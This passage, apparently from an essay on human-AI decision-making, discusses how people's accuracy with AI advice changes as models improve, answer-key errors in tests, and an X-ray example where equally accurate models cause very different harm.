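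The simulated users followed a rule under which they trusted an adviser more if it agreed with them on cases where they felt sure. The model trained for team accuracy had learned from the same rule. Real users might not follow it closely enough to preserve a 1.8-point gain.

### What happens as models improve

Greater accuracy leaves less for people to add. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had 1,501 people judge whether statements were true, with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability in front of them. This showed how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers used these results to predict how people would do with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that summer, if it could search the web:

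| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of automation and human judgement | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in that mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

A 13-point improvement in the model would raise assisted people's accuracy by about nine points, but they would go from being slightly more accurate than the AI to being less accurate. Even the best mix would beat full automation by less than half a point. The predictions assume that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model the same way they responded to one from GPT-4o in 2024. If they learned to trust the newer model more, they could do better than the predicted 83%.

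As real mistakes become rarer, errors in a test's answer key become a bigger problem. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 the answer key was wrong or ambiguous. Two very accurate models could therefore appear to make different mistakes mainly because the test contains errors.

Suppose two models each diagnose 98% of X-rays correctly, while a doctor diagnoses 70% correctly. The share of X-rays that both she and the model get wrong can then differ between the models by at most two percentage points. If she accepted opposing advice at the rates in Berger and colleagues' data, that difference would change her accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Accepting half of the correct opposing advice instead of 34% would raise her accuracy by almost five points with either model. She would probably accept more advice from such an accurate model, but how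 much she accepts would still matter far more than which model she uses.

That comparison counts every mistake equally. Suppose missing a collapsed lung does 50 units of harm and any other mistake does one. Two models each make 200 mistakes on 10,000 X-rays, so both are 98% accurate. If the first misses no collapsed lungs and the second misses 20, following the first does 200 units of harm and following the second does 1,180. A model that missed no collapsed lungs could make 1,180 mistakes, which would make it about 88% accurate, and still do no more harm than the second model. A hospital could easily overlook the problem, because a random test set of 1,000 X-rays would contain only about two of the missed collapsed lungs.
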